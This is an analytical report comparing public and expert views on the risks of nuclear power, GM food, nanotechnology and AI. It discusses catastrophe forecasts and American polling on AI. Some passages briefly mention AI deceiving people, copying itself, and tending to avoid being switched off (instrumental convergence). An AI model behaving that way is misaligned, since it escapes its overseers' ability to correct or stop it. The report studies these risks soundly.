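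Accidents changed opinion partly by undermining these assurances. In an interview for *Determining Risks with Statistics—and with Humanity* (Allman, 1985), Slovic called Three Mile Island an "expensive signal" because the reactor shutdowns that followed cost billions of dollars. When researchers repeated their earlier surveys after the accident, people imagined even worse disasters than before. A few weeks after Fukushima, the polling network WIN-Gallup International asked people in 47 countries how they viewed nuclear power now and how they had viewed it before the accident. Support had fallen from 57% to 49% overall and from 62% to 39% in Japan, though the exact size of the fall is uncertain because people may misremember their earlier opinions.

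American support has since recovered to 61% in 2025, one point below the record set in 2010, the year before Fukushima, according to Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* Support was lowest in 2016, at 44%. That was five years after the accident, and energy was cheap, so the accident explains at most part of the decline. Pew Research Center (2025) found 59% in favour of building more nuclear plants and 39% against. *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* shows that the share in favour was 43% in 2020 and has risen among both Republicans and Democrats.

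People are less keen on a reactor nearby. Gallup (2026) found that 45% of Americans favoured a nuclear plant in their own area in March 2026 and 53% opposed it. In 2001, 34% were in favour and 63% were opposed.

People can fear nuclear reactors and still support them because of climate change or electricity prices. But worry seems to have declined too. ecoAmerica's *Americans See Nuclear, Wind, and Solar as Key to Affordable Power* (2026), a survey of 1,133 people by a group that campaigns on climate change, reports that concerns about health, safety and waste have generally eased since 2018. The affect heuristic would predict this if people now find nuclear power more useful. In that case, public opinion may have moved closer to the views of radiation experts even if people learned nothing about radiation.

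### Genetically modified food

Genetically modified (GM) crops have DNA that scientists altered directly, for example to make a plant resist insects or tolerate a weedkiller. Pew Research Center's *5 key findings on what Americans and scientists think about science* (2015) compares the public's views with those of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a general scientific society. Among the scientists, 88% said GM food was generally safe to eat. Among the public, 37% agreed and 57% called it unsafe. This gap of 51 percentage points was the largest on any of 13 issues, ahead of the 42-point gap on using animals in research.

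*GMO Free USA questions the findings of a survey* (GMWatch, 2015) reports a campaign group's objection that the pollsters never tested what the scientists knew about GM food. The objection is fair, because AAAS members work in many fields and a physicist has no special knowledge of crops. But the evidence for safety comes from reviews of research, not from the poll. The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found no persuasive evidence that GM crops had caused health or environmental problems, and a review of EU-funded research reached a similar conclusion, according to Collins in *Do Scientists Understand Genetically Modified Foods?* The National Academies did regard weeds that had become resistant to weedkiller as a major problem for farmers, and they considered long-term environmental effects hard to assess. Experts are therefore most confident about the question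 the poll asked, which was whether GM food is safe to eat.

Many people did not know how much the experts agreed. In the 2015 comparison, 67% of the public said that scientists did not clearly understand the health effects of GM crops. Someone who believes this may be cautious about GM food without rejecting expert advice.

Many people who call GM food unsafe do little to avoid it. Pew Research Center found that only 35% of them always checked for GM labels when shopping, compared with 9% of those who considered it safe. Labelling was patchy at the time, but many of those who answered "unsafe" still seem to have been only mildly uneasy.

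Later polls do not show the public moving steadily towards the scientists' view. In the survey behind Pew Research Center's *The New Food Fights* (2016), 39% said that GM food was worse for health than other food. In an earlier survey, 57% had called GM food unsafe, but the 2016 question differed and let people answer that it was neither better nor worse. Genetic Literacy Project's *Pew survey* (2016), on a website favourable to the technology, nonetheless presents the change as a sharp improvement. When the pollsters repeated the 2016 question in 2018, the share answering "worse" rose to 49%. In a survey in 2019 and 2020 that let people say they did not know enough, 38% of Americans called GM food unsafe and 27% called it safe, so the results depend heavily on whether people can decline to give an opinion.

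In 2019 Philip Fernbach and four colleagues reported that opponents of GM food know less about it than other people do. They asked a representative sample of 501 American adults to rate their opposition to GM food and their concern about it from 1 to 7, then averaged each person's two ratings. Participants also rated their own understanding of GM food and judged 15 statements about science as true or false. More confident answers earned or lost more points, so scores could range from −45 to 45.

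More than 90% of the sample opposed GM food to at least some degree. With each point of opposition, the average science score fell by 1.35 points, while self-rated understanding rose by about a quarter of a point. The most opposed people therefore scored about 8 points lower than the least opposed, but thought they understood the subject better. A separate score for the five statements about genetics gave nearly the same result.

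These relationships are modest. Based on the statistics Fernbach and his colleagues report, science knowledge accounts for about 4% of the variation in opposition and self-rated understanding for about 9%. Many strong opponents must therefore have scored well on science knowledge, and many supporters badly. The pattern for self-rated understanding also reversed among people with almost no opposition, who rated their understanding higher than mild opponents did.

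In *Are GM food opponents stupid?*, an article for the campaign site GMWatch, Robinson (2019) complained that the study seemed to confirm GM promoters' low opinion of their critics. A more specific worry is that people may oppose GM food for reasons that a science quiz does not measure, such as the power of seed companies. Fernbach and his colleagues checked this with 537 people recruited online, of whom 73% gave food safety or health as their main reason. Extreme opponents were more likely than moderates to give this reason. The researchers also reversed the order of the questions, in case people had exaggerated their understanding to justify an opinion they had just given, and found almost the same result.

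In France and Germany, the most opposed people again claimed more understanding, but the fall in tested knowledge was too small to be statistically significant. An older European survey found a significant fall in 20 of 25 countries. These results don't establish that ignorance causes opposition, because someone who distrusts scientists may both learn less science and reject GM food. The quiz also did not cover studies of GM food safety, which few people on either side have read.

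In the same study, Fernbach and his colleagues asked another 499 people about climate change and found no significant relationship between rejecting the scientific consensus and either measure of knowledge. They suggest that on a politically divided issue, people adopt their own side's view regardless of what they know. It is therefore unsafe to assume that the people most alarmed about another technology, such as AI, know the least about it.

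### Nanotechnology

Nanotechnology is the engineering of materials at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 billionths of a metre, where they can behave differently from larger pieces of the same substance. Two surveys published in 2007 seem to have conflicting results on whether the public or experts worried more about it.

*Laypeople's and Experts' Perception of Nanotechnology Hazards* (Siegrist, Keller and colleagues, 2007) surveyed 375 lay people and 46 experts in Switzerland. Participants read short descriptions of 20 uses of nanotechnology and rated their risks and benefits on a five-point scale, along with those of asbestos, mobile phones and GM tomatoes for comparison. Both groups considered asbestos by far the riskiest. But the experts rated the risks of nanotechnology much lower than lay people did in every category of use, according to Nanowerk's *Trust will be a key factor in the public's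 acceptance of nanotechnology* (2007). Sunscreen, ammunition and food packaging were among the uses that worried lay people most. Uses that evoked dread were rated riskier, as in the older psychometric studies, and so were uses for which people had less trust in government agencies.

*Scientists worry about some risks more than the public* (Scheufele, Corley and colleagues, 2007) compared two US surveys that used identically worded questions, one of 1,015 adults by telephone and one of 363 nanotechnology scientists and engineers by post. The scientists and engineers were among the most cited authors in the field. The public was more worried about five of seven possible harms: loss of privacy, use by terrorists, an arms race, loss of jobs and self-replicating robots. The scientists were more worried about pollution and new health problems.

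University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Nanotech's health, environment impacts worry scientists* reports that more than 30% of the scientists feared nanotechnology would cause new health problems, compared with 20% of the public. For pollution, the figures were 20% of the scientists and 15% of the public. With samples of this size, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one on health in fewer than one in a thousand surveys. It would produce a gap as large as the one on pollution in about one in 30, so the pollution result is less certain.

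Scheufele and his colleagues noted that the Swiss experts were a small convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to reach. That is a weakness, but both results could be correct even with perfect samples, because the Swiss participants rated how risky particular products were, while the Americans said whether nanotechnology as a whole might lead to particular harms. A scientist may rate a sunscreen 2 out of 5 for risk and also agree that some of the thousands of possible nanomaterials will damage people's health.

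The American scientists' answers also expressed uncertainty more than a belief that nanotechnology was dangerous. Scheufele summed up their position as "we don't know", because the research had not been done. Most of the public had not heard of this debate. In *The slings and arrows of communication on nanotechnology*, Simons, Zimmer and colleagues (2009) concluded that people saw little risk because they had no vivid, frightening images of what could go wrong, and that their positive attitude came from hope and fascination rather than knowledge. The Swiss researchers may have supplied some of those images by describing specific products, since particles in food packaging are easier to worry about than an unfamiliar word heard over the telephone.

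Later evidence partly supported the scientists' concern. In 2014 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified one type of carbon nanotube as possibly carcinogenic to humans. The public's relative calm about health in 2007 was therefore not evidence of safety, although this finding does not make nanotechnology dangerous in general.

### Comparing the three technologies with AI

The table compares the three technologies on four points and adds AI. The entries for nanotechnology describe the situation in 2007.

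| Technology | Accident record | Agreement among experts | Benefit visible to the user | Who worried more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Long, with a few severe accidents | Broad on its risk relative to X-rays and radon | Small, since electricity is the same from any source | The public |
| GM food | Long, with no established harm to consumers' health | Strong on food safety, weaker on long-term environmental effects | Small, since most benefits go to farmers | The public |
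| Nanotechnology | Short, with little research on health effects | Weak on health and pollution | Mixed, with some products on sale and larger benefits promised | The public on most risks, American scientists on health and pollution |
| AI | Growing for fraud and cyberattacks, absent for catastrophe | Weak on catastrophe | Large for many users | Depends on the risk and the question |

The gap between the public and experts is easiest to interpret for GM food, where a long record and several reviews support the experts on a narrow question that most of the public probably got wrong. The nanotechnology scientists had no such record, so members of the public who disagreed with them were not contradicting an established finding. However, the comparison cannot show which of the four points causes a gap. Nuclear power and GM food are alike on nearly all of them, and researchers studied both because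 they were already controversial.

The evidence on the risk of an AI catastrophe is weaker than the evidence on the risks of nanotechnology was in 2007. Toxicologists could expose animals to a nanomaterial and look for damage, but no experiment can reproduce the conditions for an AI catastrophe.

Two-thirds of Americans wrongly thought that scientists did not understand the health effects of GM crops. But people who believe that experts are divided over the risk of an AI catastrophe are right, because expert estimates vary widely.

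Many people use AI and can see how it benefits them, as patients can with X-rays, so by the affect heuristic it should seem safer to them. Yet seven in ten Americans oppose an AI data centre in their area, compared with 53% who oppose a local nuclear plant, according to Gallup's *Energy*. This opposition need not come from fear of AI, because neighbours have to live with a data centre's noise and demand for electricity, while its users may be anywhere.

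Experts in the 2026 forecasting survey thought a serious AI accident was more likely than the public did. This is closer to the American results on nanotechnology and health than to those on nuclear power or GM food. But the American scientists worried more than the public about nanotechnology's effects on health and less about its effects on privacy and jobs. AI experts may also be more worried than the public about some risks and less about others.

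## How large do experts think the risks of AI are?

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) every month. Experts on this panel thought a serious AI accident was more likely than the public did. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the panel's median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. Other experts have given much higher and much lower figures, partly because they disagree about AI and partly because they were answering different questions.

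### Forecasts for slow and rapid progress

In the same survey, the panel made separate forecasts for two possible futures. In the slow one, AI is merely a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or beat the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table gives the median expert's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe in each.

| Deadline | Slow progress | Rapid progress | No assumption about progress |
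|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5% |

Forecasts of the risk if AI progress is rapid can help show whether people disagree about the pace of progress or about the danger of advanced AI. Suppose an engineer is sure that progress will be rapid and thinks this carries a 5% risk of catastrophe. An economist thinks rapid progress has only a one-in-four chance of happening, but would carry a 20% risk, with no risk otherwise. Both put the overall risk at 5%. If AI does advance rapidly, the engineer will keep her estimate and the economist will raise his to 20%.

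A consistent forecaster's overall risk estimate is the average of their estimates for each possible future, weighted by how likely that future is. If progress could only be slow or rapid, and *r* were the chance of rapid progress, the figures for 2100 would give 10*r* + 2(1 − *r*) = 5, so *r* would be 37.5%. The figures for 2050 give 25%. One person could not consistently hold both values of *r*, but the figures are medians of many people's answers, and progress may also fall between the two scenarios. The calculation is therefore rough, and suggests only that the panel thought rapid progress less likely than not.

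The institute says that moving from slow to rapid progress multiplies the risk by about five. This is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the factor is 12.5. Slowing AI down would not necessarily cut the risk to a fifth, because a world with rapid progress may also have fiercer competition between countries or weaker regulation, and the experts' estimates would include those effects. Speed itself could still be dangerous, according to the panel's written reasons, because faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. The experts disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective rules before one killed a tenth of humanity.

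The panel also put the chance of a catastrophe of this size from any cause at 15% by 2100 if progress is rapid. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI in that case and about 30% if progress is slow. Experts disagreed about AI's share partly because they classified catastrophes differently. Those who gave AI a large share argued that it will be involved in almost every kind of catastrophe, while others treated the other main causes as separate dangers. If terrorists used an AI model to help design a virus, for example, one expert might count the pandemic as an AI catastrophe and another as a biological one.

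### Catastrophes of different sizes

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reported figures that look far more alarming. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries judged 24 AI risks over three rounds, each rating only the risks they knew about. For each risk, the experts estimated the probability of five levels of harm within five years, from negligible to catastrophic, with the probabilities adding up to 100%.

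On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if governments and companies take no additional measures. The average estimate was 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deceiving people or copying itself, and 21.0% for the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks. It was 18.0% for the concentration of power in a few hands and 12.8% for false information.

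LEAP's median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at only 1%, even with rapid progress, but LEAP defines a catastrophe as killing more than 800 million people. The Delphi study used a much lower threshold, which could be met by any of more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or civilization-scale harm with no obvious price, such as the collapse of democracy. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005 and killed fewer than 2,000 people, so an AI accident of that size would count as a catastrophe in the Delphi study but fall far below LEAP's threshold.

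The losses also need not come from a single disaster. Even if AI progress is slow, LEAP's median expert expected the FBI to receive reports of $25 billion in cybercrime losses for 2026 and $35 billion for 2028, so the total would pass $100 billion before 2030. Not all of these crimes involve AI, but a Delphi expert could reach the catastrophic level by adding up several years of AI-assisted fraud, which most people would not call a catastrophe.

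Saeri and his colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion. They raised it after a pilot test because the yearly damage from some AI risks was already estimated to be higher than that. But the next level down still ended at $10 billion, so an expert who expected a loss of $50 billion had no level to choose.

The two groups' estimates look much closer when the thresholds are similar. In LEAP's survey, $100 billion of damage is also enough to count as the smaller AI accident. The experts' answers imply a roughly 15% chance of such an accident by 2031, which is within the range of the Delphi figures.

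Another part of the difference arises because the Delphi study reports means and LEAP reports medians. Both are valid, but a few very worried experts can raise a mean much more than a median. If nine experts put a risk at 1% and one puts it at 90%, the median is 1% and the mean is 9.9%.

The 18 risks also can't simply be added together, because they overlap. An AI model that helped someone build a biological weapon would count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If each risk had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. With enough overlap, the combined chance could be not much above 20%. Saeri and his colleagues did not ask the experts for a combined figure.

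The experts also estimated the risks for a future in which governments and companies take practical, cost-effective measures against them. In these estimates, the chance of catastrophe fell to 12% each for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks, and from 17% to 7% for reckless competition between developers. It stayed at 5% or more for all 24 risks. The study did not specify the measures, so the experts may have had different policies in mind.

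Experts' worries, like the public's, can differ from their own estimates of harm. When all the participants chose the three risks that concerned them most, excessive reliance on AI came eighth, although it ranked 20th for severity. This may be partly because everyone chose from all 24 risks, including those outside their field.

### The 2022 tournament

LEAP uses the same definition of catastrophe as the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the same institute ran in 2022. In the tournament, experts and superforecasters estimated long-term risks and tried to persuade one another. By the end, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, while the median superforecaster put it at about 2%.

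The superforecasters put the chance that nuclear weapons would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 4%, higher than the chance they gave AI. But they thought AI was about ten times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause human extinction, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. How forecasters rank two dangers can therefore depend on how large a disaster they are asked about.

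The 2022 tournament and LEAP recruited different people, so the drop from 12% in 2022 to 5% in 2026 does not necessarily mean that experts became less worried. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement unusually concerned with threats to humanity's survival, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. LEAP draws on a broader group. Of the 277 experts who answered one of its surveys in 2025, 97 were research staff at policy think tanks, 63 were computer scientists, 60 were economists and 57 worked in industry, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025).

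In 2025 the institute checked the tournament's forecasts on 38 short-term questions that had resolved by mid-year. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress and overestimated how much climate technology would improve.

Equal accuracy gives no reason to prefer 12% to 2%, or the reverse. Underestimating the speed of AI progress, however, is a reason to reconsider an estimate of the danger, and probably to raise it, though not by a fixed amount. The superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 when they assumed that human-level or similarly transformative AI would arrive by 2070. A forecaster who accepts LEAP's figures of 2% and 10%, and raises her chance of rapid progress from 20% to 60%, should raise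 her overall estimate from 3.6% to 6.8%. But the same progress might also reassure her, for example if more capable AI models turned out to be easier to control.

More recent forecasts had the same bias. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. The leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic, and developments they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that over the previous nine months LEAP's experts had raised their expectations of AI's impact.

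### Surveys of AI researchers

The best-known survey of people who build AI included many more experts but used a vaguer question. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and asked some of them how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 who answered this version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

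This 5% matches the LEAP median for 2100 only by coincidence, because the researchers' question had no deadline and covered a different outcome. Humanity could lose control of its future without a tenth of the population dying, and a disaster could kill a billion people but leave the survivors able to recover. The table lists these estimates.

| Group | Event | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
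| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 5% (median) |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | The same | 2100 | 12% (median) |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 2100 | About 2% (median) |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | None | 5% (median), 16.2% (mean) |
| Delphi experts, 2025 | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in damage or comparable harm from dangerous capabilities | 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |

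When Grace and her colleagues asked researchers about extreme outcomes, between 37.8% and 51.4% gave at least a 10% chance of something as bad as extinction, depending on the question (*Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?*, 2025). The lower figure comes from a question that assumed AI better than humans at every task (*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025). Without that assumption, researchers who doubted that such AI would ever exist would have given a lower chance.

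Researchers' policy views alone do not show how large they think the risk is. More than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). One researcher might support this while putting the risk of extinction at 2%, and another might put it at 10% but oppose a slowdown because they expect enormous benefits from AI or think a slowdown would fail.

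News reports more often quote individuals. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of the probability of "doom" that range from less than 0.01%, by the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Geoffrey Hinton gave 10–20% and Yoshua Bengio gave 20%; both shared computing's Turing Award with LeCun. These people did not all mean the same thing by "doom", and they are prominent figures, not a representative sample of experts.

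The conditions attached to experts' statements about AI risk easily get lost. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gave about 50% with no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) records all three estimates. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the safety researcher Paul Christiano gave no number but saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon.

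Even a careful source can change which outcome an expert's estimate refers to. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the chance of human extinction at 25%. But according to *An International Agreement*, he gave 10–25% as the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for human civilization, which could fall well short of extinction.

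### Who is an expert on AI risk?

No profession has expertise in every part of AI risk. An AI catastrophe requires that someone builds a sufficiently capable system, that it behaves dangerously or someone misuses it, and that nobody stops the harm before it kills hundreds of millions of people. If an expert gives these steps chances of 50%, 20% and 30%, each assuming the earlier ones have happened, their overall estimate is 3%. A machine learning researcher may know a lot about the first step but little about the third, which depends on governments, armies and hospitals. Doubling any of these figures doubles the estimate, so an error outside the expert's field matters as much as a proportionally equal error inside it.

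In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tested how well AI experts know the arguments about catastrophic risk. He surveyed 111 people with graduate training, publications or work experience in machine learning. All of them knew something about machine learning algorithms, but 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding being switched off, because these help with almost any goal. Similarly, 58% knew as little about scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors.

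Field found that experts who knew AI safety ideas such as scalable oversight tended to be more worried about AI. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. The experts' beliefs fell into two clusters. Some saw future AI as a controllable tool and thought people overstated the risks, while others saw it as an agent that might develop drives of its own. Field suggested that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it.

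That explanation is plausible but weakly supported. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, so the two share only about 5% of their variation. The causation may also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. When Field had participants read short texts, including arguments about AI risk, their opinions hardly changed. Some participants may also have known the idea without knowing its name, since about half agreed that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, although most did not know the term "instrumental convergence".

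The worried experts were themselves slightly less familiar with the technical side of machine learning. Safety researchers tended to disagree that people overstate catastrophic risks, averaging 1.57 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. But the safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that there were only seven of them, and most of the safety researchers Field reached had taken part in the same fellowship. Still, 77% of all participants agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

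By contrast, Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy experts, although *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes about half of all the variation in the forecasts to disagreement between experts. LEAP's early surveys mostly concerned AI's progress and its effects on society rather than catastrophe. LEAP's categories also do not separate safety researchers from other experts, so a divide like the one Field found could exist within each profession.

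### Who answers, and what they stand to gain

Experts who answer a survey about AI risk may care more about the subject than those who ignore it. Suppose 200 of 1,000 researchers would put the chance of catastrophe at 20% and the other 800 would put it at 1%. The average for all 1,000 would be 4.8%. If 40% of the worried researchers reply but only 10% of the others do, each group sends 80 replies and the survey average is 10.5%, even if every reply is honest.

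Response rates are low enough that who chose to respond could affect the results. Field received answers from about 10% of the people he emailed. Of the 826 invitations that Saeri and his colleagues could trace, 163 led to a completed survey. They also recruited people through professional networks and a self-nomination form, and they acknowledge that such volunteers may be more concerned than experts in general. Asking people only about their own specialities may have raised the figures further, since someone who studies AI-assisted cyberattacks probably chose the subject because it seemed dangerous.

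An extreme case shows how large the effect of self-selection can be. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the audience of a Harvard University event on AI existential risk answered almost the same question that Grace and her colleagues had asked researchers. Before the event, the audience's average answer was 50.5%, compared with the researchers' 16.2%. Self-selection probably explains much of the gap, but it can't explain all of it, because the audience was not made up of AI researchers, more than two years had passed, and the wording differed slightly.

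Commercial interest could push estimates in either direction. A company may play down the dangers of its products to avoid regulation. It may also talk them up, because a technology that could threaten civilization sounds worth investing in, or because strict rules would burden smaller rivals. Several heads of AI companies have warned of extreme risks while continuing to build the technology, and outsiders can read these warnings as sincere or as marketing. Estimates from employees whose warnings could harm their employer are harder to dismiss as self-interested. But safety researchers have interests too, since their funding depends on others believing the danger is serious.

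Saeri and his colleagues reported the Delphi answers only in aggregate, and this anonymity reduces the pressure on individuals. They also say that their funder, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, reviewed the study's design but did not influence the results. These precautions do not remove beliefs that people have absorbed over years in a company or research community.

### Forecasts without feedback

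Most professional forecasters improve by finding out when they were wrong, which takes a very long time for rare events, even those that are not catastrophic. Suppose an expert gives a 1% chance to each of 100 unrelated accidents and none of them happens. The chance of this result is 37% if the true risk of each accident was 1%, and still 5% if it was 3%. A hundred resolved forecasts would therefore barely rule out a risk three times as high as the expert's estimate, and no expert has a comparable record for AI catastrophes. The tournament's 38 short-term questions tested whether people could anticipate technical and social change. That skill is relevant, but it differs from judging whether a dangerous system would kill a tenth of humanity.

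The Forecasting Research Institute has also collected forecasts from AI models. In September 2026, the median forecast of four leading models was a 6% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, more than double the LEAP experts' figures. The individual models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The institute reports that an AI model matched superforecasters on its forecasting benchmark in July. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models the AI researchers' question about extinction or disempowerment, and their typical answer was twice the researchers' median. These models learned from human writing, including the experts' arguments and estimates, so their answers are not an independent check on the experts' views.

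## How alarmed is the public about AI, and how much depends on the question?

Most Americans told pollsters in autumn 2026 that AI worried them. In September, Quinnipiac University Poll asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" It found that 73% were concerned (38% very and 35% somewhat), while 14% were not so concerned and 11% were not concerned at all.

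From 13 to 15 September, the London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico. The Express Tribune reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that another 22% saw a very small risk or none.

Other polls that autumn found similar unease. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that most Americans worried AI models would act on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it. In an October AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Worry was also rising in Britain, according to YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*.

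The United States is among the more worried countries. In spring 2025, Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited. In the median country, 34% were more concerned and 16% were more excited. About half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned, compared with 16% in South Korea.

### The choice of answers

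Headline figures depend on which answers a pollster adds together. For *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) asked 2,519 American adults in October 2025 how risky AI would be for society. Their headline figure of 48.6% combines the top two of five answers. Adding the middle answer, "somewhat risky", would have raised it to 85.6%. The table shows how much the headline figures shrink if only the strongest answer counts.

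| Poll | Question | Strongest answer only | Headline figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Concern that AI could threaten human survival | 38% | 73% |
| Public First for Politico, September 2026 | Risk that AI could destroy humanity | 17% | 63% (reported as "about two-thirds") |
| Eom and colleagues, October 2025 | Risk of AI to society | 19.9% | 48.6% |

The answer labels matter too. Eom and her colleagues call their top two answers "very or extremely risky" in the summary, but "mostly risky" and "very risky" in the table of results. A moderately worried respondent would probably find it easier to choose "mostly risky" than "very risky".

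When a survey offers a middle answer, many people choose it instead of taking a side. Roser (2026) compares five American surveys that used random samples in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*. In Pew Research Center's survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited, and 37% chose the middle answer. Quinnipiac offered no middle answer when it asked in September whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's daily lives, and 53% expected more harm while 34% expected more good.

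The share with a negative view is almost the same in both surveys, but the share with a positive view is nearly four times as high in Quinnipiac's. Concerned respondents outnumber enthusiastic ones by nearly six to one in the first survey, while pessimists outnumber optimists by about three to two in the second. Part of the difference must come from the questions, since a person can expect AI to be useful without feeling excited about it. Roser found more negative than positive views in all five surveys, so that result does not depend on the wording, although the size of the gap does.

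Quinnipiac also asked people which concerned them more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. Misuse by humans was the greater concern for 52%, and autonomous AI was for 33%. Because people had to choose, these figures show which danger they fear more, but not how much they fear either one. The CBS News poll, which did not make people choose, found that most Americans worry about AI acting on its own.

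The number of Americans who want to halt AI development also depends on the alternatives a poll offers. In the Politico poll, 48% said AI was good enough and development should pause, while 31% wanted it to continue. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% said companies should stop developing powerful AI systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. Some people who chose a pause in the Politico poll probably wanted a slowdown, which was not one of the two positions reported.

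Even the apparent divide between the parties varies between polls. In a poll from 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Yet in the Politico poll a few days earlier, Democratic and Republican voters were equally likely to choose "almost certain".

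People can also agree with statements that seem contradictory. Eom and her colleagues found that 69.5% expected the use of AI in science and technology to have harmful unintended results and 51.7% expected it to have valuable ones. The two figures add up to more than 100%, so at least a fifth of the sample must have expected both. A pollster who asked only one of the questions would have found a pessimistic or an optimistic majority, depending on which one they asked.

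Answers also depend on what people think "AI" includes and whose risk they have in mind. The same survey described AI as a technology found in self-driving cars, military programs and law enforcement, among other things. Given that description, 48.6% of respondents saw a high risk to society, compared with 40.3% when the question was about generative AI, which produces text, images and music. Fewer saw a high risk from AI to the average American (34.7%) or to themselves (24.1%).

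The last two figures, 3.2 out of 5 for the average American and 2.8 for oneself, are hard to reconcile. The average American's risk is the average of everyone's personal risk, so the average ratings should match if people judged both accurately and used the scale in the same way. People apparently expect AI to harm others more than themselves. The higher rating for society is easier to defend, because AI could damage elections or trust in the news without much affecting any one person.

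The margin of error in news reports doesn't account for differences in question wording, which can move a result by 20 percentage points or more. It describes only how far the result might differ by chance from the whole population's, if the sample were random. For the Politico poll it was 2.2 points, which is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the sample size, 2,064.

How pollsters recruit people can matter almost as much. Roser left out surveys of panels that anyone can join, which can produce very biased results. In one such survey, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew Research Center asked its randomly recruited panel the same question, the figure was 3%. Such errors distort estimates of rare, extreme opinions the most, so showing that a small minority is certain of doom requires a better sample than showing that most people are uneasy.

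### Seeing a risk and giving it priority

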